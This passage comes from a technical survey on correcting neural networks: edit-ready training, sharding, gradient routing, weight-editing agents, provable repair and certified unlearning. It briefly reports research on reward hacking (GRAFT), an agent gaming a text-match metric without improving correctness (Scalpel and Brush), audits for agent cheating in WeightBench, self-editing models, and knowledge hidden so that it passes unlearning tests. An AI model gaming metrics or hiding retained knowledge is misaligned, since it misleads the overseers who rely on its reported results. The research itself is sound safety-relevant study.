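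Cheng and colleagues report the opposite, that freezing the edited layers erases more edits than training every layer. But their comparison may contain an error. For AlphaEdit on Llama-2 after training all layers, they report an efficacy of 98% for 100 edits and 90.55% for 1,000, the same figures their main results list for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. For Llama-2, the main results list 61% to 66% for 100 edits and 52% to 57% for 1,000 with the two low-rank methods. With the edited layers frozen, efficacy was 72% and 60%. If the main results are the right comparison, freezing preserved slightly more edits, as Wen found.

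## Training networks so that they are easier to correct

The methods described so far work with whatever forward map ordinary training produces. A developer who expects to make corrections can instead change the training so that later edits need smaller weight changes, or so that the developer knows from the start which weights to remove.

Sinitsin and colleagues proposed the first approach, editable neural networks, in 2020. As *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) describes it, the method simulates a correction during training by taking a few gradient steps on some examples. It then adjusts the original weights so that such corrections succeed without harming other predictions.

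### Rehearsing edits during training

Ropinski and Kranz adapt this idea to language-model agents that correct a network without using gradients. The agents inspect the network's weights and activations, edit the weights, and run the network to check the changes. In a pilot study, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly edited the last layer of image classifiers, along the difference between the images whose classification it had to correct and other images. Ropinski and Kranz's method, Edit-Ready Training (ERT), simulates edits of this kind during training.

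The last layer multiplies an image's features by W to get a score for each class, so the features are the layer's keys. Suppose the edit should move one bird species from class y to class t. ERT averages the keys of four images of the species, subtracts the average key of other images, and derives a direction d from the difference. One version of d marks the eight features that differ most, and another uses the whole difference, scaled to length 1. ERT then adds βd to row t of W and subtracts it from row y. For an image with key k, this shifts the gap between the two scores by 2βd·k in favor of the new class. If the species has the mean key μ and the old class leads by m on average, the new class wins by 1 when

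β = (m + 1) / (2d·μ).

The training loss has two extra terms, both computed with the edited layer. One penalizes failing to put four other images of the species in class t, and the other penalizes changing predictions on unrelated images. The gradients pass through the formula for the edit to all the network's weights, including those in the earlier layers that compute the features. ERT then discards the edited layer.

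This can improve the conditioning of the inverse problem. Suppose the species has the mean key (1, 0.1), other images have (1, 0), and the old class leads by 1. Then d is (0, 1) and β is 10. If training strengthens the second feature until the species has the key (1, 1), β falls to 1. An unrelated image with a stray 0.01 in its second feature then shifts by 0.02 instead of 0.2.

Ropinski and Kranz tested this on nine combinations of task, dataset and network. Each agent received five or eight images with the wanted labels and 64 images whose predictions should stay the same. Their main score is the success rate minus the rate of side effects. For GPT-6 Astra, the average score was 0.63 with ordinary training, 0.71 with editable training and 0.74 with ERT. For Opus, it was 0.60, 0.68 and 0.72. ERT's advantage over ordinary training is statistically clear, but its lead over editable training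 could be due to chance.

The table compares ordinary training with ERT for five of the nine combinations, with Opus as the editor. All figures are percentages.

| Task and network | Success | Side effects | Accuracy before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bird species (Waterbirds), ResNet-18 | 51 → 73 | 10.1 → 10.7 | 87.5 → 91.4 |
| Move a bird species (Waterbirds), ViT | 39 → 85 | 5.9 → 8.5 | 87.5 → 93.2 |
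| Move a concept (CIFAR-100), ViT | 84 → 88 | 2.9 → 2.0 | 93.1 → 93.0 |
| Fix a confusion (Entity-30), ResNet-50 | 45 → 77 | 1.4 → 3.2 | 91.2 → 90.7 |
| Fix misread sketches (PACS), ViT | 88 → 91 | 7.0 → 11.0 | 90.0 → 85.0 |

ERT helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit. Side effects rose in eight of the nine combinations, though some of the increase may be because more edits took effect. On the sketches, ERT also lowered accuracy by five points before any editing.

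Most of the benefit appeared with the first edit. After one edit, Astra's average score was 0.77 on ERT networks and 0.69 on ordinary ones. The first edit also lowered overall accuracy the most, by about 10 points for Opus and 5 to 10 for Astra. Later edits recovered much of this loss, but accuracy still ended 3 to 4 points below that of the unedited networks, whatever the training method.

On Waterbirds with ResNet-18, Opus's changes to the last layer had a median norm of 7.5 in ordinary networks, 1.4 after ERT and 1.6 after editable training. Better conditioning would make the changes smaller, but so would larger features. If training made every feature five times as large, a fifth of the weight change would have the same effect, including the same side effects. The higher success rates are better evidence that the features became easier to edit.

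The rehearsed edits don't have to match the agent's edits closely, since seven variants of the rehearsal gave Opus about the same score. The quality of the editor matters more. ERT didn't reliably help three open-weight models.

### Separate shards for exact deletion

Unlearning is hard mainly because the trained model often doesn't determine the model that retraining without the deleted data would produce. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) avoids this problem with a scheme called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each model also receives its data in slices, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can start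 from the last checkpoint before the deleted example was added.

This makes deletion exact because the developer retrains, though only on a small part of the data. The developer has to keep the data and the checkpoints, which is consistent with the lower bounds on how much information exact unlearning needs.

Sharding can also lower accuracy, because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, and every prediction requires running all the models. It saves less retraining when many deletion requests arrive together. With 20 equal shards, one deletion affects 5% of the shards, but 20 random deletions affect about 64% of them on average (1 − 0.95²⁰). Sharding also does little to help remove a capability, because the examples that teach it are probably spread over every shard.

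### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A developer can make a capability removable by deciding before training which weights will hold it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a way to do this by controlling which weights each kind of data can update. The developer then knows in advance that setting the reserved weights to zero will remove the capability. The hard part is deciding which data should update which weights, which the paper compares to choosing a network architecture by intuition and trial.

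*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units for the unwanted subject. Examples labeled as belonging to that subject update only the reserved weights. For examples labeled as safe, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Examples with uncertain labels train the whole network as usual.

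The usual alternative, filtering out unwanted data before training, depends heavily on accurate labels. When Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish, filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few Spanish examples. Missed labels affected masking less, because even the unlabeled Spanish examples mainly updated the reserved weights. Masking preserved English somewhat less well than filtering did.

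They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Masking took 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Fine-tuning the masked model on biology text took 92 million tokens to bring its biology back to the level of an ordinary model, as many as after strict filtering. It took 13 million after unlearning with RMU.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each feed-forward layer for every restricted subject. Training data on a subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes the shared weights too. Switching modules on or off then gives different users different capabilities from a single model.

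Each score here is the share of a full ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. On children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on the general data and 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 on both for separate models trained on filtered data. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. A model that never saw a topic still learns much of what it needs from other stories, so a score near zero isn't a realistic goal.

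GRAM also performed nearly as well as filtering in an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning after training did, although the test allowed only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning. Supporting five sets of capabilities took a fifth of the training compute that five filtered models would need. However, the data on restricted subjects also updates the shared weights, so deleting a module does not guarantee retrain equivalence.

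*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning, where a model may learn to exploit flaws in how its reward is calculated. The method, GRAFT, trains a removable adapter, a small set of added weights, to learn the unwanted behavior. Each update takes about as much compute as one in ordinary adapter training. In some small runs, the exploits decreased only after the reward had stopped rising, so those runs took more compute overall.

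All these methods require the developer to choose before training what to make removable. If an unforeseen fault appears later, someone has to find its cause in a network that wasn't trained to make that fault easy to remove.

### What agents achieve when they edit weights directly

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues gave the name "weight-space programming" to having agents write weights. According to *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the main result was that GPT-6 Astra raised a small language model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing about 0.016% of its weights. Most of the improvement came from stopping the model from getting stuck in loops.

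Hu and colleagues had Astra attempt the same task three times, starting from the same model. All three edits changed the same matrix, but one changed 1,023 weights and raised accuracy by 29 points, another changed about a million and raised it by 5, and the third changed about two million and raised it by 27. In 6 of the 16 editing runs across all tasks, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement.

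Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, score agents on 42 tasks. Task gain, S⁺, is the improvement an edit makes as a share of the largest improvement possible. Collateral damage, D, is the drop in performance on separate tests, and counts as zero if performance rises. The overall score is

S⁺ · e^(−2.23D),

minus up to 10% for a large edit and up to another 10% for heavy use of compute. A drop of 0.1 in the model's other abilities therefore reduces the score by 20%.

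Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 on the 13 repair tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.57 but attempted only nine of them. These figures are lower bounds, because a run that the automatic audit flags for possible cheating scores zero until a person reviews it. Even so, Marasini and colleagues report that no agent came close to a gradient-based fix when repairing a language model.

Some tasks ask for edits that Marasini and colleagues consider impossible because the model never learned the necessary knowledge. Agents have to distinguish these from edits that are merely difficult, which in Hadamard's terms means deciding whether a solution exists. The Claude models scored about 0.49 to 0.50, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26.

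A model can also edit itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice problems. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, partly because fewer answers hit the length limit. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

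An edit can improve the metric an agent optimizes without improving the behavior the metric is meant to measure. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to improve a small model's answers to differential equations, scored by how closely the text matched a reference solution. The scores rose considerably, but the share of correct solutions did not change, because the agent had only taught the model the reference's notation. On a second task, classifying emotions, the edits did improve the answers. A standard regression method did about as well on that task when given the agent's choice of which weights to edit, so finding the right place to edit seems to have been an important part of the agent's contribution.

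### Whether diagnosis adds information

*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn from the network itself. The researchers damaged vision models in ways that mimic mistakes people make when moving a model to a new system, such as storing weights in the wrong order. Opus 5.5 then had to decide whether anything was wrong, name the cause and undo it, using a small set of labeled images and at most 50 calls to run the model. The table shows the median percentage of lost performance recovered for five kinds of damage to an image-segmentation model. The script was a repair program the researchers had written for other kinds of damage, and fine-tuning used the same 200 labeled images the agent had.

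| Damage | Agent | Script | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of one layer's weights reversed | 100 | 92 | 91 |
| Filters shifted by one position | 100 | 69 | 69 |
| Input channels in reverse order | 100 | 0 | 62 |
| Pairs of classes swapped | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| Normalization weights and biases exchanged | 100 | 61 | 91 |

The agent and fine-tuning had the same labeled examples, so the agent's advantage must come from the weights and activations and its general knowledge of how networks work. In one case, Li and colleagues raised an object detector's score for "background", which made it miss objects. During training, the gradient for the bias of class k is pₖ − 1 if k is the right class and pₖ otherwise, where pₖ is the predicted probability. The probabilities sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the biases at its starting value, close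 to zero. Two of the three agents found a sum of 6.03, all of it in the background bias, and subtracted it; the true error was 6. They needed no labeled examples for this, while fine-tuning the last layer on 200 labeled images recovered 67% of the lost performance.

Across all of Li and colleagues' experiments, repair succeeded in 115 of 124 runs with a correct diagnosis, 8 of 25 with a partly correct one, and none of 13 with a wrong one. Some faults may be easier both to diagnose and to repair, so these figures alone don't prove that correct diagnoses caused the repairs to succeed. But when Li and colleagues gave a program the true cause, the program recovered at least 93% of the loss for every kind of fault in their main comparisons. For many of these faults, naming the cause leaves only one weight change to make, whereas many different changes could fit the labeled examples.

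Diagnosing a damaged network requires a reference to compare it with. Many vision models store the typical mean and variance of each layer's activations, but vision transformers don't. The agent repaired 4 of 12 damaged transformers and declared another 4 healthy when it lacked these statistics, but repaired 8 and missed none when it had them. Even a correct diagnosis can't restore lost information. When the damage erased the detector's stored statistics, the agent identified the problem every time but recovered only 59% to 72% of the loss.

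An agent isn't always necessary. After seeing the agents' solutions, Li and colleagues wrote a script that repaired 30 of 48 damaged models, compared with the agent's 33. Unlike the script, the agent didn't need to be told what kinds of fault to look for.

Evidence from inside a network is especially useful when a partial repair doesn't improve the score. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted two or three bugs in each of 42 networks so that fixing any one alone recovered less than 20% of the lost performance. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% on average in 25 minutes, and most of the other 18 models recovered between 10% and 38%. Agents usually found the bugs, but often undid a correct edit because the score had not improved. On one text classifier, Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both fixed the first bug. Fable dropped the fix, but Astra kept it because the repaired layers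 resembled healthy ones, and went on to solve the problem. Giving Gemini 4 Neon two hours raised its recovery on nine of the problems from 25% to 83%.

Diagnosis can therefore supply information that a list of failing examples lacks, but the best evidence comes from networks that once worked and then suffered a reversible fault. Diagnosis can't supply the new answer when a fact has changed. The weights of a model trained before Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May contain no information about the change, so the new answer has to come from the specification. Diagnosis might still show where to make the edit, though Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a fact is stored did little to predict where editing it would work.

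## Which guarantees can be given

Test scores are the only evidence that most of the corrections described so far work. A guarantee is stronger because it proves that the corrected model has some property under certain assumptions. Researchers have proved guarantees about a model's outputs on listed inputs, its closeness to a retrained model, and whether an observer can distinguish the two. The guarantee developers want most, that a correction has no side effects on any other input, is the hardest to obtain.

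### Correct outputs on listed inputs

ROME's formula guarantees the edited layer's output for a given key but not the model's answer, because the later layers are nonlinear. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids this problem by changing the network's architecture.

In the small network y = −max(x, 0) + max(x − 1, 0), the second unit is active, meaning above zero, only when x is greater than 1. Raising its input weight from 1 to 2 turns it into max(2x − 1, 0), which doubles its slope but also makes it active whenever x is greater than 0.5. Because one weight controls both the slope and the point where the unit becomes active, the output for a fixed input is not linear in the weight, and finding a repair is NP-hard even if only one layer may change.

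Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore keep two copies of the weights. One copy decides which units are active on each input, and the repair never touches it. The other copy computes the output using those decisions. The copies start out identical, so the network initially behaves as before. If the repair then changes one layer of the second copy by Δ, the output on an input x is exactly

N(x) + J(x)Δ,

where N is the original network, J(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to that layer's weights, and Δ is written as a single column.

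Suppose the output should be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5 (it is now −0.5) and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5 (it is now −1). Let a and b be the changes to the two units' input weights. The outputs become −0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b, so the requirements are linear inequalities in a and b. A linear program, which minimizes a linear quantity subject to such inequalities, gives a = 0.6 and b ≈ 1.13 as the smallest total change. If the inequalities have no solution, solving the program proves that no change to this layer of the two-copy network can meet the specification. ROME and MEMIT do not check whether a solution exists.

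The same method can cover infinitely many inputs if the network is piecewise linear. The inputs then fall into regions, and within each region the same units are active and the output is linear. A repair can't move these regions, because the first copy of the weights is fixed. A linear function stays within given limits throughout a flat-sided shape if it does so at the corners. To keep the output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, we only need to check 0.5, 1 and 1.5, checking 1 once from each side. Setting a = −0.2 and b = 0 meets all these conditions.

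Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, on photographs that such networks often get wrong. They compared the repair with fine-tuning at two batch sizes. Every method in the table got all the listed photographs right. The figures are the percentage points of accuracy each method lost on about 500 ordinary photographs.

| Photographs to fix | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
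|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 8.2 to 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 11.1 to 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 13.4 to 15.4 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the repair works, because they come from whichever layer lost the least accuracy on those same 500 photographs. Repairing early layers could reduce accuracy much more. With all 752 photographs, seven of the ten layers had a solution, two provably had none, and the program ran out of time on the remaining one.

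Fine-tuning did better than provable repair in a second experiment, on handwritten digits obscured by fog. The specification covered 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it through every amount of fog in between. The better of two repairs raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5% and lost 5.9 points on clear ones. Fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate reached 79.5% and lost 3.2 points, although another learning rate lost 31.4 points. So a provable repair does not necessarily generalize better, but it guarantees the specified behavior at every point on the lines and has no learning rate to tune.

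The third test used a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. The safety rule covers a five-dimensional range of situations, but the method for finding regions works only in one or two dimensions for a network of this size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired the network on ten flat slices through the range. The repaired network obeyed the rule everywhere on those slices and still got all 5,466 previously correct test points right. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other violations, but 290 remained, so the guarantee did not extend to the whole rule.

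A repair of this kind needs the weights and the specification but no training data, and the largest one in the table took eight and a half minutes. It does not constrain the outputs on inputs outside the specification. In the small example, the first repair makes the output jump from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, where the original network gave −1.

### Confining a repair to one region

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leave the original weights unchanged and add a small patch network for each faulty region. Their method, REASSURE, works only on networks built from max(x, 0) units.

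REASSURE first finds the linear region that contains the faulty input. A linear program then finds the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the whole region meet the specification. To confine the correction, REASSURE builds a support network g(x) that equals 1 on the region and falls quickly to 0 outside it. The patch adds

max(p + Kg − K, 0) − max(−p + Kg − K, 0)

to the output, where K is at least as large as p ever gets. This expression equals p where g is 1, and zero where g is 0.

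In the small example, suppose every x from 1 to 2 should give an output between −0.2 and 0. The output there is −1, so the smallest correction is p = 0.8. If g falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 0.9, the output for every x below 0.9 does not change, and the function has no jump.

Fu and Li prove that if g falls steeply enough, the outputs don't change in any region that does not border the repaired one. Bordering regions that already met the specification still meet it. They also prove that a patch always exists. Because the patch adds weights, it avoids the conflict between new and preserved outputs that can make an edit to a fixed matrix impossible.

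These repairs make the network larger. On a simplified aircraft network with about 3,000 weights, each repaired region added 66 weights on average, so fixing all 87 faulty regions nearly tripled the network's size. Accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%, while the two-copy method, which doubles the number of weights, reduced it to 85.6%.

The patches may also be too local to be useful. Fu and Li repaired 100 misread digits from a test set of 10,000, and accuracy on that set rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. Those 100 digits account for the whole gain, so there is no sign that the patches fixed any others. This is to be expected if each linear region is so small that it rarely contains two real images.

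Their largest test used a version of AlexNet, an image classifier, with about 60 million weights. They attached the patches near the end of the network to keep the linear programs small. This loses the guarantee of locality for input images, because images that are far apart can produce similar internal features. After 50 repairs, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with 68.9% for the two-copy method.

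AlexNet is less than a hundredth of the size of LLaMA-3-8B. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) continues the work on patches, and *WARP* (2026) addresses guaranteed repair for the inner layers of language transformers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use such patches for unlearning in *PRUNE*, which is unrelated to the PRUNE that shrinks accumulated edits. To unlearn an example, they add a patch that makes the model misclassify it, and prove that predictions on the remaining training data stay the same. They call this certifiable unlearning, but the certificate covers only the misclassification. Li and colleagues point out that a retrained model often gives nearly the same output on a deleted example as the original model did. Forcing a mistake can therefore move the model away from the retrained one, though the mistake is easy for an auditor to check. The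 patch also leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who can remove it gets the original model back.

### Closeness to a retrained model

Certified unlearning instead compares the probabilities of possible results. Training and unlearning both involve randomness, so each produces a distribution over models. An unlearning method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set O of possible models,

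P(unlearned model in O) ≤ e^ε · P(reference model in O) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. The reference is the result of some procedure that never uses the forget set. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one model as for the other, apart from a tiny allowance.

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, obtain this guarantee by adding noise. They first shorten the weight vector, if necessary, to a maximum length C₀. Any two models are then at most 2C₀ apart, and enough random noise makes their distributions overlap. Doing this in one step takes noise with a variance of

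8C₀² ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

on every weight. For the values above, the noise on each weight is about 9.7 times as large as C₀, the maximum length of the entire weight vector. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector is about 1,400 times as long as the weight vector.

Their main method spreads the noise over many training steps on the retained data. At each step, it limits the length of the gradient to C₁, takes a step of size γ and adds a little noise. Over T steps, the variance needed at each one is

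9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

More steps reduce the effect of the starting point, but each step also adds a gradient that could differ between the two models. The best number of steps is C₀/(γC₁). A second version limits the length of the weight vector after every step, instead of the length of the gradient. Once the certificate holds, ordinary training on the retained data repairs the damage.

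Koloskova and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network of 20,000 weights and a random tenth of the data as the forget set. The noisy steps reduced accuracy almost to zero. The table shows how many passes through the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise in one step | Limited gradients | Limited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
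| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Limiting gradients or weights reduced the number of passes by 33% to 50% at the two lower targets, but by only 20% to 23% at 50% accuracy. On a harder task with 100 classes, Koloskova and colleagues applied unlearning to only three final layers, on top of a network pretrained on public images. The certificate still covers the whole model, because the pretrained network was not trained on the forget set and stays unchanged. Reaching 60% accuracy took 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. The method needs the retained data, and they expect it to become less effective in larger networks, where noise affects more weights.

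The guarantee also limits what a developer can keep from the original model, including what it learned from the retained data. The required noise doesn't depend on how similar the two starting models are, and the theorem doesn't restrict how they were trained, so the guarantee must hold even if one of them is an untrained network. If the procedure almost always reaches 50% accuracy within 23 passes when it starts from the original model, it must do so at least 37% of the time when it starts from an untrained one. Koloskova and colleagues take the fast recovery as a sign that useful information survives the noise. Some may, but the guarantee limits how much the original model can pass on.

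In return, the certificate's bound still holds after later changes to the weights, provided both models are processed in the same way, whether by rounding, fine-tuning or even retraining on part of the forget set. After any of these, a forgotten fact is at most about 2.7 times as likely to be recovered as it would be from the reference, again apart from δ. The uncertified methods that quantization and relearning defeated have no such bound.

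*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* proves a different kind of closeness. Under suitable assumptions, long training leads a classifier toward weights that satisfy the optimality conditions for separating the classes with the widest margin. The paper counts unlearning as successful if the resulting weights point in nearly the same direction as weights that approximately satisfy those conditions for the retained data. For nearly perpendicular inputs, one gradient ascent step of the right size achieves this without noise. In a linear classifier, only one direction satisfies the conditions exactly, so the result is close to the retrained model. In a two-layer network, several directions may satisfy them, so the step can end near one that retraining would not have reached.

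### What a sample of the retained data is worth

A developer may have only some of the retained data. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, work out how accurate unlearning can then be for least-squares models with far fewer weights than examples.

Suppose a model estimates the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5, and the developer must delete the 9. The deleted value lies 4 above the estimate, and two values remain. Subtracting 4/2 from 5 gives 3, the average of 2 and 4. Their method, unlearning least squares, generalizes this correction. With retained inputs X̃, forget inputs X and forget labels y, it changes the trained weights θ to

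θ − (ñ/N)(X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹Xᵀ(y − Xθ),

where N is the number of retained examples and ñ is the number the developer still has. The formula needs the inputs of the retained sample but not their labels. It works because the gradients on the retained and forget data cancel at the trained weights, so the forget set reveals the gradient on the data the developer no longer has.

With high probability, the distance from the best weights for the retained data is at most a constant times

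√(p/N) + f·g·√(p/ñ),

where p is the number of weights, f is the forget set's share of all the data, and g is the distance between the best weights for the forget set and the best weights for the retained data. Full retraining has the first term too. The second is the price of not having all the data. If the forget set is 5% of the data, g is 1 and the developer kept 1% of the retained examples, the second term is about half the first.

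Xie and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. When f·g is at most 1, no method with the same information can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. This complements the proof that forget-only unlearning can fail by quantifying how much even a small retained sample helps. The result doesn't cover networks whose features change during training. It also concerns accuracy rather than privacy, so the corrected weights may still reveal something about the deleted examples.

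### Whether an observer can tell

A stricter definition, borrowed from cryptography, requires an unlearned model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) states this as a game. An observer who knows the unlearning method chooses the training data and receives the trained model. The observer then chooses the forget set and sees two models in random order, one unlearned and one retrained without that set. The method passes if no efficient observer can identify the unlearned model noticeably more than half the time.

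No deterministic unlearning method can pass the test if training is random. The observer has the original model and the forget set, so they can run the method, obtain exactly the same unlearned model, and conclude that the other model is the retrained one. This strategy fails only if retraining happens to produce the same weights.

The published proof has a gap. Brimhall and colleagues define random training as having at least one bit of Shannon entropy, an average measure of unpredictability, but the proof requires a limit on the probability of the most likely model. The conclusion still holds if the observer can see the weights. The observer then guesses right when the two models differ and can flip a coin when they match, so the probability of a right guess is 1 − p/2, where p is the probability of a match. This probability is close to one half only if retraining almost always gives the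 same model, and one bit of entropy rules that out for models of realistic size.

An unlearning method can fail the game even if the resulting model contains nothing from the forget set. For example, retraining from scratch with a fixed, public random seed would fail because the observer could repeat the retraining. The theorem shows that unlearning must use secret randomness to pass.

Brimhall and colleagues also built observers that never rerun the unlearning method. They tested four methods on an image classifier, using random forget sets of various sizes. The observers picked out the unlearned model more than 60% of the time at every size, and 100% of the time when the forget set was a whole class. One observer measured how far each model's predictions had moved from the original's, because unlearned models tend to stay closer than retrained ones. Another used a standard test for whether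 an example was in the training data. Some methods had reduced the score on that test well below a retrained model's, which let the observer identify the unlearned models.

One of the four, certified deep unlearning, has an (ε, δ) certificate, but the observer guessed correctly every time at every noise level tested. Brimhall and colleagues say the method can never pass because it is not randomized, but they also describe its main setting as the amount of noise it uses. If it does add noise, the theorem doesn't apply. An (ε, δ) certificate is also a weaker guarantee, since with ε = 1 an observer who sees just one model could guess correctly up to 73% of the time.

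Differential privacy limits the effect of any one training example. Brimhall and colleagues argue that when it provides the guarantee, making ε small enough to pass the game also leaves the model no more useful than an untrained one. If changing one example has a negligible effect, so does changing all of them one by one, which means the model can't have learned anything from its data. Exact deletion avoids this problem. For example, a nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training examples, so it passes once the relevant ones are deleted.

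### Certifying without a retrained model

In practice, a developer has no retrained model to compare with. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, examine whether tests can replace that comparison. They taught invented facts to nine language models with up to 1.7 billion weights, with repeats that brought the total to 45 cases. For each case, they also trained a reference model on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. They ran the tests on 820 unlearned models and on the reference models.

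The first certificate combined a check for remaining knowledge with limits on the loss for retained facts and on how far the model drifted when someone taught it the forgotten facts again. These fixed limits were too strict for the models tested. Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models passed, but the retrained references also passed in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the original model, which had learned the retained facts and forgotten nothing, failed the limit on retained facts in 41 cases.

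The check for remaining knowledge worked much better. It uses new phrasings to compare the forgotten facts with similar facts the model was never taught. If the forgotten facts are significantly easier for the model, it has retained some knowledge of them. In a final test with fresh phrasings, the check rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

Such a check needs enough comparison facts. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight rank lowest, so the p-value cannot be below 1/70. Correcting for 20 candidate models at the usual 5% level requires a p-value of at most 1/400, so the check could not have rejected any model, regardless of which facts the model retained. With 16 comparison facts, the check rejected 498 of the 820 models.

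Passing the tests is weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. Only 28% of the models that passed were close enough to the level of a never-taught model to count as equivalent, judging by how much independently retrained references differ. Yang and Yeung also tried hiding the knowledge by lowering a model's scores for the forgotten answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of the 45 cases, the altered model passed every test based only on outputs, even with limits set from a retrained reference model. Under those limits, 38 of the 820 unlearned models were certified, but a developer would need a retrained model to calculate them.

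Yang and Yeung prove when a test can work without the reference. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that the drift measure correctly ranks the candidates that have forgotten enough. A reliable rule for choosing among them then exists only if the available evidence determines how well the retrained model would perform on the forgotten facts. If two situations give the developer the same evidence but need different answers, any rule must fail in one of them, as in the example of the two datasets behind one threshold.

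The TOFU benchmark of invented authors is such a difficult case. Its retrained model can partly guess the forgotten answers from the style of the others, with a loss of 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 on facts it never saw. The check rejected all 16 candidates in every run because no amount of sensible forgetting could raise their loss to the level of never-taught facts. A developer can detect this problem in advance by giving the base model the evidence for each fact and measuring how well it guesses. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the gap measured using a retrained model. A developer can use the estimate to decide when not to issue a certificate, but not to choose the best unlearned model.

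### No side effects on any other input

A finite list of tests cannot by itself rule out side effects everywhere else. For example, Fu and Li's patches can change a network's output by any amount inside one small region and leave every output beyond a thin border unchanged. If no test input falls in the region or its border, the patched and unpatched networks get identical results. Text prompts are discrete, so a developer could in principle test them all, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

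Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If a developer draws 3,000 prompts independently from some source and finds no side effects, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of prompts from that source cause any. At a million prompts a day, that could still mean almost a thousand prompts with side effects. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts from other sources or limit how bad the rare side effects are.

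A guarantee for every input requires an assumption about how the model behaves between the tested inputs. One option is to assume a limit on how fast the side effect can change. If the side effect is zero at a test input and can grow by at most L per unit of distance, it is at most Lr within a distance r of that input. But every possible input must then be within r of a test input. Even with only two brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs for a model that reads 784-pixel images of digits.

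Piecewise linearity is a stronger assumption that lets Sotoudeh and Thakur check only the corners of each linear region. The number of regions limits this approach because it grows roughly as mⁿ for a network with m units and n input dimensions.

Even in a single linear layer, any nonzero edit Δ changes the output for some inputs, so a guarantee that covers every input can only limit the size of the change. A key of length c shifts the output by at most c times the largest singular value of Δ. This bound requires no tests, but it is often too loose to be reassuring. In the main two-input example, ROME's edit can shift the output for a key of length 1 by at most 5.02, and the hypothetical computer-code key shifts it by 5. The bound also applies only to the edited layer's output, and later layers may amplify the shift.

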